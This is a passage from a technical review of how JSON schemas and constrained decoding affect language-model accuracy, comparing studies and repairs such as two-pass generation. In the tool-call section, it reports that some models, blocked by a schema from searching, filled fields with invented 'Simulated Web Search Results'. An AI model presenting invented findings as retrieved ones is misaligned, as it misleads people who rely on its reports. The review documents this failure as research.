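Part of the larger gain from thinking is unrelated to formats. Qwen3-32B's free-text score on mathematics rose from 84.4% to 93.7% with thinking on, so its formatted answers would have improved even if the format had not lowered their accuracy.

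The 11 cases that got worse may also have little to do with formats. Eight were on the logic puzzles, where thinking lowered OLMo 3 7B's score from 69.3% to 51.7% even in free text. The researchers capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and long thinking can reach such a limit before the model gives an answer. Verma had this problem with Qwen3-8B, which scored about 27% on grade-school maths in free text with thinking on and about 91% with it off.

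On writing tasks, two-pass generation restored part of the lost quality, but thinking beforehand did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. Thinking may have helped less than it did in maths because a model can work out a maths answer in advance and copy it into a field, whereas in a writing task it must still compose the text inside the format.

Conversion can also cause large losses. When Qwen3-8B had a LaTeX grammar but no worked examples, it lost 31.3 points on the logic puzzles in one pass and 36.3 in two. In the two-pass run, the first call had produced ordinary free text, so the loss must have come from the conversion or from reading the answer out of the result. With two worked examples in place of the grammar, the two-pass score was 4.5 points above free text. Combining the repairs did not always prevent a loss. When OLMo 3.1 32B used thinking first and converted in a second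 call, it scored an average of 9 points lower on mathematics than it did in free text with thinking.

The repairs also affect what a reader can learn from the record. In two-pass generation, the model solves the problem in free text and then writes a structured version. Only the free text can have influenced the original answer, so a developer who stores only the structured version loses the more informative part of the trace. With extended thinking, much of the useful reasoning is in the thinking text, which a provider may summarise or withhold.

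### When a repair beats the original

In the table, the two-pass score is higher than the free-text score in 15 of 18 cases. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B's recovery rate is (7 + 5) ÷ 5, or 240%. The model had only 5 points to recover, so something other than recovery must account for the other 7 points.

One possible explanation is that the model gets a second look at the problem. In *ThinkTwice*, Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematics problems and then review their own solutions, without changing the format or hinting at whether the solutions were right. Before any extra training, the review raised Qwen3-4B's average across five benchmarks from 56.0% to 64.1%, and OLMo 3 7B's from 58.7% to 63.4%. These scores measure the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. On MATH-500, which Lee and colleagues also used, the gains were about 4 and 2 points, respectively.

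A similarly named paper, *Think Twice* (2025), reports smaller gains from repeatedly showing a model its previous answer and asking it to answer again. Over four rounds, QwQ-32B rose from 80.3% to 83.1% on competition mathematics and from 65.9% to 68.1% on GPQA. Neither experiment tested a call that asks only for a conversion, but a model that rereads a solution to convert it may notice a mistake.

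The second call may also make the answer easier to find. Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of reading free-text answers to Last Letter Concatenation. Qwen3.5-2B scored 22.4% when a program searched its text for the answer and 62.9% when a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted it. The larger model may also have corrected some answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 85.9% with the program, extraction by Qwen3-32B added less than a point.

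The results in the table partly fit this explanation. On mathematics, where a language model judged every answer, two-pass scores were between 1 point below free text and 3 points above it. On the science questions, where a program searched for the letter of the chosen option, four of the six models gained between 4 and 8 points. However, Lee and colleagues considered the program reliable in every format, and a second pass could help more on some subjects than on others.

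A fairer test would also give the free-text baseline a second call, asking the model to restate its answer in plain words, and would read all the answers the same way. The results show that two-pass generation usually removes the loss, but without that control we can't tell whether all of the improvement came from separating reasoning from formatting.

### Puzzles that went better in a template

Some models did better in a structured format even in one pass. Lee and colleagues found that several of these gains came from weak free-text scores. SmolLM3 3B scored 22.9% on the science questions in free text, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Limiting its output to valid choices could raise that score without improving its reasoning.

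OLMo 3.1 32B seemed to benefit from all four formats on the logic puzzles. But 16% of its free-text responses were guesses with no reasoning, which the templates prevented by requiring text in a reasoning field. When the researchers excluded the guesses, three of the four gains vanished or became losses.

Nemotron 3 Nano did better on the puzzles in JSON because it solved them differently. In free text, it tended to start by filling in a table of who lived where, before working through the clues. An early mistake in the table then spread to the rest of the solution. JSON has no natural place for such a table, so the model worked through the clues in order in the reasoning field.

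GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved most convincingly, gaining between 4 and 13 points on the puzzles, depending on the format. For each model, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen cases in which the structured answer was right and the free-text one wrong. In most of these, the model had deduced the wrong person or object in free text, so the failure was not a scoring error. The template seems to have helped both models apply the clues more consistently. Neither improved on the science or mathematics questions.

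## Hard tasks, spare capacity and the claim that strong models pay nothing

Lee and colleagues found that three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when a prompt asked for a format. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan argues that such models look unaffected only because the questions are too easy for them. On this view, filling in a format uses some of the limited capacity a model needs to solve the problem, so the model gets more answers wrong only when it has little capacity to spare. If that is right, even the strongest models should lose accuracy once the problems are hard enough.

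Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 easy problems from GSM8K and 100 hard ones, which Fan calls MATH-Hard. The hard set comes from competition problems at the top difficulty level of the collection MATH-500 is drawn from.

### The same form in JSON and in prose

Fan's JSON prompt requires much more than reasoning and an answer. Before giving the final answer, the model must restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and use, and describe a strategy and its pitfalls. It must then write out each step with its inputs, result and a check, and suggest an alternative method.

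Fan's prose control requires the same content under plain headings, which separates the effect of these demands from the effect of the syntax. The MATH-Hard scores below are averages of three runs.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, free text | GSM8K, JSON | MATH-Hard, free text | MATH-Hard, prose form | MATH-Hard, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
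| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.0 | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On GSM8K, JSON changed no score by more than 4 points. On the hard problems, it made no difference to Sonnet's score, but Haiku lost 36.2 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 28.0. About 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 28 points came from the extra demands and 19 from the JSON. An XML version of the form lowered scores by similar amounts for all three models that JSON had harmed.

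### Haiku ran out of room

Truncation explains Haiku's loss more simply than competition for capacity does. Of its 100 JSON responses, 49 hit the 2,048-token cap, usually before reaching the answer field, which came last. Fan still reports no parsing failures, because the scoring program took the last number in the text whenever it could not read the answer field. That number was rarely the answer, and 45 of the 49 responses counted as wrong. Haiku got about 47 problems wrong in all, so only two or three of its finished responses can have been wrong.

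With a cap of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose to 81.7%, though 9% of responses still hit the limit. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points lost.

The points lost to truncation overlap with the 28 attributed to JSON based on the prose control. At the larger cap, Haiku scored about 3 points higher in JSON than it did on the prose form at the smaller cap. Fan reports no prose result at the larger cap, so there is no good evidence that JSON syntax lowered Haiku's score beyond the loss from using the long form in prose.

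Fan also classified the errors on 35 problems that Haiku solved in free text but not in JSON, and attributed 20 of them to omitted reasoning. Fan interprets this as Haiku stopping its derivations early to fill in the remaining fields. The cap could also explain the missing reasoning, because nearly all of Haiku's wrong answers came from responses that hit it, and those responses lack the end of their derivations.

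Verma produced much the same score without imposing a format. Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on grade-school maths questions with a cap of 256 tokens, and 59.2% of its responses hit the limit. With a cap of 512 tokens, it scored 92.0% and 3.0% of responses hit the limit. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a test of models' environmental decisions, reports a more extreme case. Tight caps left about 95% of two reasoning models' responses without a readable choice. Letting the models finish reasoning and then extracting the choice with a schema made at least 96% of responses usable.

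Fan counts truncation as capacity competition because the format and the reasoning share one token budget. However, that budget is a different kind of limit from a model's ability to do two things at once, because the developer can raise it.

### Why Haiku lost nothing in the ten-model study

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Haiku scored 91.8% on MATH-500 in free text. Asking for JSON raised the score by 1.1 points, and enforcing JSON raised it by 3.0. Their schema had only two fields, their cap was 8,192 tokens, and their problems covered all difficulty levels. Any of these differences might explain why they found no loss.

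Fan provides a way to separate them by also testing three shorter schemas on the hard problems. One required only the answer, another required reasoning and an answer, and the third required an approach, a list of steps and an answer.

| MATH-Hard accuracy (%) | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Long form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
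| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With a two-field schema like the one Lee and colleagues used, Haiku lost nothing on the hard problems either, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the conflict. Nor does the long form alone, since Haiku lost only 4.7 points with it when the cap was 8,192 tokens, and none on GSM8K. The large loss appeared when a long form was combined with a low token cap and problems with long solutions. Difficulty probably mattered mainly because hard problems take more tokens to solve. The two studies are compatible, and neither shows that Haiku reasons much worse in JSON when it has enough tokens to finish.

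The answer-only results may not all show performance without written reasoning. GPT-4o fell to 17.0%, as expected of a model that could not write out its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7%, although it had scored only 10% when a forced tool call left it no room to reason. It probably wrote its working outside the JSON despite the instruction, and Haiku may have done the same. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models told not to reason often still write out their reasoning, especially on maths.

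### A loss that truncation does not explain

The best evidence for Fan's theory comes from GPT-4o-mini, whose responses all fit within the original cap. Its accuracy fell from 58.3% to 47.1% to 36.3% as the schemas that included reasoning got longer. In a separate comparison, its median response was 752 tokens in free text and 852 in the long form, so it wrote more but solved fewer problems. The long form requires a check on every step, which should make the record easier to inspect, but about two thirds of the answers in those records were wrong.

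JSON syntax by itself did much less harm. In OpenAI's JSON mode, with no schema, GPT-4o-mini scored 51%, compared with 60% in free text and 34% in the long form. The 9-point difference from free text was not statistically significant.

The long schema hurt GPT-4o-mini's performance, but these results don't show why. Fan acknowledges that the schemas differ in prompt length, number of fields and depth of nesting all at once. The long schema also seems to have been written for word problems, because it requires a number and a unit at every step. Factorising a polynomial produces neither. The prose control has the same requirement, but a model writing prose can more easily give an equation instead. Some of the 19 points attributed to JSON may therefore come from a poor fit between the schema and the problems.

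A complicated schema need not lower accuracy. *Prove What You Can* (2026), a study of logical inference, used a schema with separate parts for goals, derivations, matches and verdicts, each beginning with a free-text reasoning field. Scores were within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Dividing the problem into goals may have raised scores, which could hide a small loss caused by the format.

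Most of the evidence that formats do little harm comes from simpler schemas. Tam and colleagues deliberately used only two fields, and Nguyen and colleagues left complex formats on demanding tasks to future work. Their results give little evidence of how a model performs when a developer asks for twenty fields.

### Sonnet's unexplained drop

Sonnet's score of 93.0% in the long form is the main evidence that a strong model can use a heavy format without losing much accuracy. When Fan later repeated that condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in free text and with the shorter schemas stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model and keeps the original figure in the tables.

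Something may have changed on Anthropic's side, but anyone who used the long form during the later runs would still have got about 30 points less than in free text, from the same model on the same problems. If Sonnet had started writing longer responses, the 2,048-token cap could have caused the drop, as it did for Haiku. Fan gives no truncation rate for the later runs, so we can't tell whether Sonnet had reached a limit of its own or run out of tokens. In either case, the claim that strong models lose nothing does not hold for these runs.

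### Reasoning first, with a shorter form

Fan proposes delaying the formatting. A single prompt instructs the model to solve the problem in natural language, write a separator and then put the solution into JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, so the method recovered about 80% of the loss. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% in free text, recovering 87%.

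The delayed prompt also shortened the form. Its JSON contains only a restatement of the problem, a list of steps and the answer. The closest comparison is the schema that asks for an approach, steps and an answer with no free reasoning beforehand. Haiku matched its free-text score with that schema but fell 7 points short with the delayed prompt, so the shorter form could account for Haiku's whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini lost about 12 points with the short schema and only 3 with the delayed prompt, which suggests that reasoning first helped it. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the two formats were tested in separate batches, and GPT-4o-mini's free-text score varied by up to 6 points between batches.

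For Haiku, a shorter schema, a higher token cap and delayed formatting each recovered most of the loss, as expected if the model had mainly been short of tokens. Only raising the cap keeps the full form, with its checks and alternative methods. Delayed formatting instead gives the reader the free text in which the model solved the problem, followed by a brief structured account of it.

### Does spare capacity predict the loss?

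To test the theory across tasks, Fan added logic puzzles, object-tracking puzzles and university-level multiple-choice questions. Fan used a regression to predict whether each answer would be correct based on the format, the benchmark and the model's capacity, defined as its average free-text accuracy on the *other* hard benchmarks. Models with less capacity lost significantly more accuracy in JSON (p = 0.004).

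That analysis treats the 16 combinations of model and benchmark as separate clusters, but they come from only four models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released by OpenAI in 2024, lost accuracy most consistently. Their training may have mattered as much as their capacity.

A model's free-text accuracy on a task is a poor guide to how much accuracy it will lose in a structured format. On the hard problems, Sonnet and Haiku were less than a point apart in free text but 36 points apart in JSON. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o-mini in free text but lost less than half as much. On the object-tracking puzzles, GPT-4o-mini scored 90% in free text and lost 24 points in a structured format, although Fan's rule of thumb is that formats are safe when a model scores above 90%.

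In Lee and colleagues' results, too, the effect of a format doesn't track a model's free-text accuracy. OLMo 3.1 32B and Haiku both scored between 91% and 92% on MATH-500 in free text, but asking for JSON lowered OLMo's score by 4.7 points and raised Haiku's by 1.1. Grok 4.1 Fast scored lower in free text, at 78.3%, and gained 2.1 points with JSON. All six open models scored lower on the graduate-level science questions than on the mathematics, but formats changed their accuracy significantly in only 7 of 48 comparisons on science, against 41 of 48 on mathematics. The science set was smaller, so small effects were harder to detect, but the average losses there were not clearly larger.

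Fan measures spare capacity in tokens to address the contrast between Sonnet and Haiku. On 77 hard problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Fan takes this as a sign that Sonnet reasons more efficiently. But on the multiple-choice questions Sonnet's median was 4 tokens, barely enough to name an option. The count seems to measure how much a model writes. A model that writes little is less likely to hit a cap and has less written reasoning for a format to displace.

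Fan's theory fits the results better once truncation is removed. Haiku's loss, the largest reported in support of the theory, shrinks to 4.7 points, much closer to Sonnet's original result, and the correlation between capacity and loss across all of Fan's tests rises from 0.51 to 0.67. The theory remains plausible for GPT-4o-mini, but nobody has yet distinguished it from an explanation based on differences in training.

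### Seven answers on AIME

Fan uses results from Claude Opus 4.7 to directly challenge the idea that structured formats don't hurt frontier models' performance. On 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model got 128 right in free text (96.2%) and 121 in JSON (91.0%). With JSON, ten answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Opus lost 17 right answers and gained 9, which is also compatible with chance (p = 0.17).

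Combining the two sets gives 27 losses and 12 gains, with a p-value of 0.024, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. Adding 500 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, raises the p-value to 0.17. On those problems, Opus lost 41 correct answers and gained 40. Fan excludes them, arguing that they were too hard for Opus for the format to matter. But Opus solved 144 of them (28.8%) in free text, so it had many correct answers to lose.

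The AIME result also fits the theory poorly, because a model that scores 96% should have capacity to spare. Fan expects the largest losses where a model solves 50% to 70% of the problems, but notes that Opus 4.7 does not score in that range on any public mathematics benchmark. These tests neither establish nor rule out a loss of about 5 points.

With extended thinking on, Opus scored 94.7% on AIME in JSON. Fan puts the remaining loss at 2.3 points, or three answers, which was not statistically significant. The improvement with extended thinking is in the same direction as the one Lee and colleagues found in open models, but it amounts to only five answers.

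### Tests on newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Fan's comparison on the models that followed Opus 4.7. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) records how the outputs of nine models break a schema, but not whether their contents are correct. Parikh's tests of answer variety did include newer models. Asking for JSON made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers less distinctive by 0.65 bits and Claude Sonnet 5's by only 0.05, so recent models still differ in how they respond to a format.

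The closest test of accuracy had a result in the opposite direction from Fan's. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, in which the models had to decide whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. The tasks came in pairs that looked alike but called for different decisions. When the prompt included explicit JSON requirements, the share of pairs in which Astra got both tasks right rose from 76.7% to 98.3%, and the other two models also improved.

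All of Astra's responses were already readable before the change, so better syntax can't explain the gain. The added requirements specified what each kind of answer had to contain, which may have made the choice between them clearer. The experiment had no free-text condition, so we can't tell whether Astra would have done better still without JSON.

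## Blocking invalid tokens during generation: valid outputs with wrong contents

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of any output that the model finishes, and it slows generation modestly, by 5% to 21% in tokens per second in Verma's measurements. But it changes the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens, which can also change the contents of the output.

### One mask per token

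At each step, the decoder sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (masking), scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1 (renormalising), and then draws a token.

Suppose a schema accepts only two answers, "Boston" and "New York", and the model would start its reply as follows (the numbers are invented):

| First token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
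| New | 48% | 60% |
| Boston | 32% | 40% |
| Well | 20% | 0% |

The mask allows "New" because it can still lead to "New York", but after "New" the model gives "Orleans" a probability of 90% and "York" only 10%. The mask blocks "Orleans", so "York" becomes certain. Constrained decoding then returns New York 60% of the time and Boston 40%.

Now suppose the model writes freely and the developer discards every answer that doesn't fit the schema. The model writes "New York" with probability 0.48 × 0.10 = 4.8% and "Boston" with probability 32%. Of the remaining answers, 32 ÷ 36.8 = 87% are Boston and 13% are New York. Both methods return only valid answers, but their most likely answers differ.

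Reddy and colleagues give the general formula. They call the total probability of the permitted tokens at a step the feasible mass, written α. Masking divides by α at each step, so for a complete output of T tokens:

> probability with masking = model's own probability ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

For New York, the feasible masses (α) are 0.8 and 0.1, so masking makes New York 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1) = 12.5 times as likely as before. For Boston, the only α below 1 is 0.8, so masking makes it 1.25 times as likely. Discarding invalid answers would instead have multiplied both probabilities by 2.7 (1 ÷ 0.368). Masking gives the largest boost to outputs that pass through a point where the model was likely to write something invalid.

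*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Its grammar accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model assigns the same probability to every five-digit binary string, each valid one should appear 1/17 of the time. With masking, 00000 appears half the time, because half of the outputs start with 0 and can then continue only with more 0s.

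### Looking ahead in the grammar

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to reproduce the model's own distribution over the valid outputs. In the example, that means 87% Boston and 13% New York. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the correction depends on a quantity called expected future grammaticality. This is the probability that the model, continuing freely from a given point, would end with a valid output. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by it and then renormalises:

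> corrected probability of a token ∝ model's probability × expected future grammaticality

"New" has an expected future grammaticality of 0.1 and "Boston" of 1, which gives 0.048 and 0.32, the same ratio as before.

This sum is easy with two cities, but in a real grammar the decoder would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number can grow exponentially with length. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, therefore estimates the sum from its own samples. It first assumes that every permitted token leads to a valid output, which amounts to ordinary masking. Whenever it finds an invalid continuation, it subtracts that continuation's probability from its estimates. After sampling "New" once, it would subtract the probability of "Orleans" and choose "New" less often.

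*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer et al., 2025) explains that ASAp must find each error before it can correct for it. When many errors are possible, ASAp is about as slow as generating freely and discarding the failures. The paper's own method accepts some distortion in exchange for speed, and it performed about as well on the tasks tested as methods that allow no distortion.

Özgü and colleagues tested ASAp on grammars for bit operations and database queries. It ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking, and its outputs were on average further from the correct distribution. Their alternative uses a small separate model to predict expected future grammaticality from the state of the parser, the part of the decoder that tracks the position in the grammar. They train this model on 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar. The method reduced the distance from the correct distribution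 to between a fifth and a quarter of that under masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

These figures measure closeness to the model's own distribution, which is useful only if the model tends to be right. On one task, *GrammarRL* (2026) found that none of the several other sampling methods it tested, including one that corrects for masking's bias, did meaningfully better than greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Reinforcement learning with the grammar enforced raised the score from 0.34 to about 0.55.

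### A grammar with no room to reason

Even an exact correction would not prevent some wrong answers. Reddy and colleagues give an example in which a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and fill in a JSON object with one field, "answer". Under constrained decoding, it wrote 27 instead of 14. They note that the opening brace and the field name had very low probability because the model would normally have started with a sentence. They add up the logarithm of 1/α over all steps and call the total a "projection tax".

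But every valid output starts with the same brace and field name, so those steps divide the probability of every answer by the same amount. They cannot make 27 more likely relative to 14, and grammar-aligned decoding would have started from the same characters. The model seems to have simply stopped partway. Dividing 81 by 3 gives 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, and the schema had no place for the remaining steps.

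In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved that a model constrained by a grammar of this kind can solve only problems in TC0. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, its arithmetic precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and the grammar allows a finite set of answers.

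Under these assumptions, the computation behind one token fits within TC0. A finite set of answers also limits the number of tokens, so the whole computation stays within TC0 however long the question is. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", such a model probably can't decide correctly, for every network of one-way streets, whether there is a route from one point to another. It could do so only if TC0 equaled a larger class called NL, and researchers widely believe the two are different.

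The remedy is a grammar that accepts free reasoning followed by a valid answer. Banerjee and colleagues show that for any polynomial-time procedure, some model of the same type can carry it out by writing one token per step. They prove only that such a model exists, so a trained model may still reason incorrectly.

The theorem concerns questions of unlimited length, so it does not predict how many points a model will lose on grade-school arithmetic. It also does not apply to most schemas in the dispute over JSON. A schema with a free-text reasoning field before the answer allows infinitely many outputs and already has the structure that Banerjee and colleagues recommend.

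Their experiments separate the effect of the mask from the effect of missing reasoning. They gave nine models word problems with variables in place of numbers and asked for a formula. When the models had to answer without reasoning, adding the mask changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points. The researchers' method, also called CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only between double angle brackets, where the formulas go. It scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning with no mask. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% with the mask and no reasoning, 29% with free reasoning and no mask, and 38% with CRANE. Some of that gain came from fewer malformed formulas, since the share that parsed rose from 82% to 94%.

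### The half-hour meeting that lasted three hours

Ray tested how small models answer when a schema leaves no room for reasoning. Three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 questions on arithmetic, strings of letters, tracking objects, logic and choosing tool arguments. One prompt asked for JSON without enforcing it, and a hard schema then allowed only an answer.

| Average of three small models | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
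|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answers in usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong outputs | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement barely changed the number of successes for software that can only use valid objects, but it did change the kind of failure. Without enforcement, a parser rejected more than a third of the outputs, so the developer could have tried again. With enforcement, nearly nine in ten outputs passed the parser but contained a wrong answer. A larger model, with 3 billion parameters, also lost accuracy, falling from 39.0% to 23.7%.

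The calendar test avoids the problem of malformed output, because every output was valid in both conditions. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests for meetings. It filled in 91.5% of them correctly when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. The 30-minute meeting booked as 180 minutes came from the enforced condition. The object looked something like this (all details except Leo's name, the tool's name and the duration are invented):

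```json
{
  "tool": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Budget meeting",
    "date": "2026-06-02",
    "start_time": "10:00",
    "duration_minutes": 180,
    "attendee": "Leo",
    "topic": "budget"
  }
}
```

A stricter schema would not help much, because some meetings do last three hours. Only a comparison with the request reveals the error.

All 104 failures under the hard schema included a wrong duration, and in 102 of them it was the only error. A general loss of reasoning ability would probably have affected dates and times as well. The pattern looks more like a fault in how the model and the decoder handled the duration field, but Ray does not identify the cause. Ray repeated the answer-only tests, but not the calendar test, on a second decoding engine. The two Qwen models behaved similarly there, but SmolLM2 did not.

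The prompts may also have differed between conditions. The template that Ray publishes for the calendar test names the tool but does not list the fields. Yet without enforcement, the model produced the right field names 200 times out of 200, so it must have received them from somewhere. If only one condition's prompt included them, the 43.5-point loss does not measure the effect of enforcement alone.

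Ray also designed a typed trace, in which the schema covers the reasoning as well as the answer. For the question about the red and blue balls, it has a separate entry for each operation. In the following version, the names of the operations are Ray's and the layout is invented:

```json
{
  "trace": [
    {"operation": "initial_total", "result": 12},
    {"operation": "add_red", "result": 16},
    {"operation": "remove_blue", "result": 13},
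    {"operation": "final_total", "result": 13}
  ],
  "answer": 13
}
```

This format makes reasoning easier to inspect than any other in Ray's experiments, because a program can check the number of steps and their results without interpreting prose. Ray included it in a smaller test on four models but reports no score for it, so its effect on task performance is unknown.

In the scores Ray does report from that test, accuracy was higher when the model had room to reason. It was 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema, 31.5% with a request for JSON, 36.5% with an enforced schema that included a field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before packaging the answer. In the calendar test, the packaging method lost no accuracy, but only because a program copied the answers from the run without enforcement.

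### Tool calls that the grammar forbids

Masking can also stop a model from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) investigated a company's agent that had stopped using its tools after developers turned on a JSON schema for its answers. The paper tested seven models on tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. With tools available and no schema, all seven called tools every time. After the schema was added, the six open-weight models never called one, while the closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, still did every time. There were only five rounds per condition, but a drop from 100% to 0% in six models is unlikely to be chance.

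They found the cause by following the schema through the serving software. Qwen models start a tool call with a tag whose first character is "<". The schema requires the reply to start with a brace, so the decoder sets the probability of "<" to zero and the call can never begin. The size of the schema made no difference, and neither did a setting that is supposed to force the model to use a tool. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did not help, because training changes the model's probabilities but the decoder still sets the probability of "<" to zero afterwards. The researchers traced the cause only for Qwen's tag format in one serving system, SGLang, so it is only inferred for the models with other formats.

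The outputs were valid, but some were misleading. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" although it had not searched. Some outputs had a field stating that a search was needed, but the trace contained no search. A reader who saw only the final JSON could easily mistake invented findings for retrieved ones, whereas the empty record of tool calls would have shown that no search took place.

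Li and colleagues fixed the agent by splitting the task into two passes. In the first, the model can use tools and responds without a schema. In the second, the software adds the tool results to the context, turns the tools off and enforces the schema. Tool use returned to 100% and all outputs remained valid, but the method needs an extra model call and a longer context. In principle, a grammar that accepted either a tool call or a final JSON object at each turn would avoid the conflict without a second pass.

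### Why measurements of enforcement disagree

Lee and colleagues attributed most of the loss to asking for a format, but Verma, like Reddy and colleagues, attributed it to enforcing the format. On Verma's 200 grade-school maths questions, asking for JSON changed accuracy by −3.4 to +5.7 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisier result) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B (from 80.5% to 55.2%).

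Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are sorted by whether the enforced format had room for reasoning.

| Comparison | Room for reasoning | Effect of enforcement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of six open models | Yes | −1.6 |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | +1.5 to +3.7 |
| Ray, average of three small models | No | −8.7 |
| Reddy and colleagues, six models | None in the published example | −9.4 to −27.6 |
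| Verma, three models | Not stated | −1.2 to −25.3 |

In Reddy and colleagues' tests on competition maths, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% in free text and 71.2% when the prompt described the JSON schema without enforcing it. With the unenforced schema, the model probably still wrote out its working and added the JSON object at the end. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field removed that working, and accuracy fell to 43.6%. Any answer-only format would cause this loss, so a comparison like this can't show that blocking invalid tokens caused it.

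Verma's results are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% under enforcement, which is unlikely for a model its size without written reasoning, so the grammar probably allowed some. Llama may have had the same room to reason but not used it. Llama lost 25 points in Verma's tests, but enforcement doesn't always cause such a loss. The same model lost nothing under enforcement in Geng and colleagues' tests, where the prompts had a reasoning field and a worked example. To find out which case applies, a developer can check whether the outputs still contain reasoning.

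### Drafting first, or switching the grammar on late

Reddy and colleagues' repair is a version of two-pass generation. The model first writes a free-text draft, then writes the final output with the schema enforced and the draft still in context. If the draft ends in "x = 14", the tokens of an object containing 14 become much more likely, so the mask changes the model's token probabilities less.

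On grade-school maths, drafting raised a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0% and a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. The extra computation does not explain all of the gain. When the models instead produced 13 constrained answers and took a majority vote, they averaged 73%, compared with 78% when they wrote one draft and converted it.

The competition maths results allow a calculation of the recovery rate, because Reddy and colleagues report free-text scores for the same models.

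| Model size (parameters) | Free text | Answer-only JSON, enforced | Draft first | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 74% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% | 76% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 33% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 28.6% | 35.0% | 60% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% | 39% |

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models still scored more than 17 points lower than they did in free text. Their drafts should have been about as good as their free-text answers, so much of the remaining loss probably arose during conversion or scoring. Backslashes are one possible cause. Mathematical notation often uses them, as in LaTeX's `\frac`, but JSON gives them a special meaning. If the model doesn't double the backslash, the string can still be valid JSON but no longer contain the same formula.

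*Thinking Before Constraining*, by Nguyen and colleagues, avoids the second call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the token that would end the reply. The decoder then applies the grammar while the model completes a short JSON object with the answer, which adds only 10 to 20 tokens. The paper compares this method with the 2024 two-pass results, in which Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers from free text. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% with the new method against 74.7% with two passes on grade-school maths, 69.1% against 70.1% on Last Letter Concatenation, and 39.0% against 27.0% on Shuffled Objects. The larger gains probably come more from better answer extraction than from better reasoning.

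A poorly chosen trigger can cut the reasoning short. If the trigger is a brace and the model writes one in the middle of a formula, the grammar switches on before the reasoning is finished, and generation stops once the object is complete. This is less of a problem with CRANE, which returns to free text after each closing bracket.

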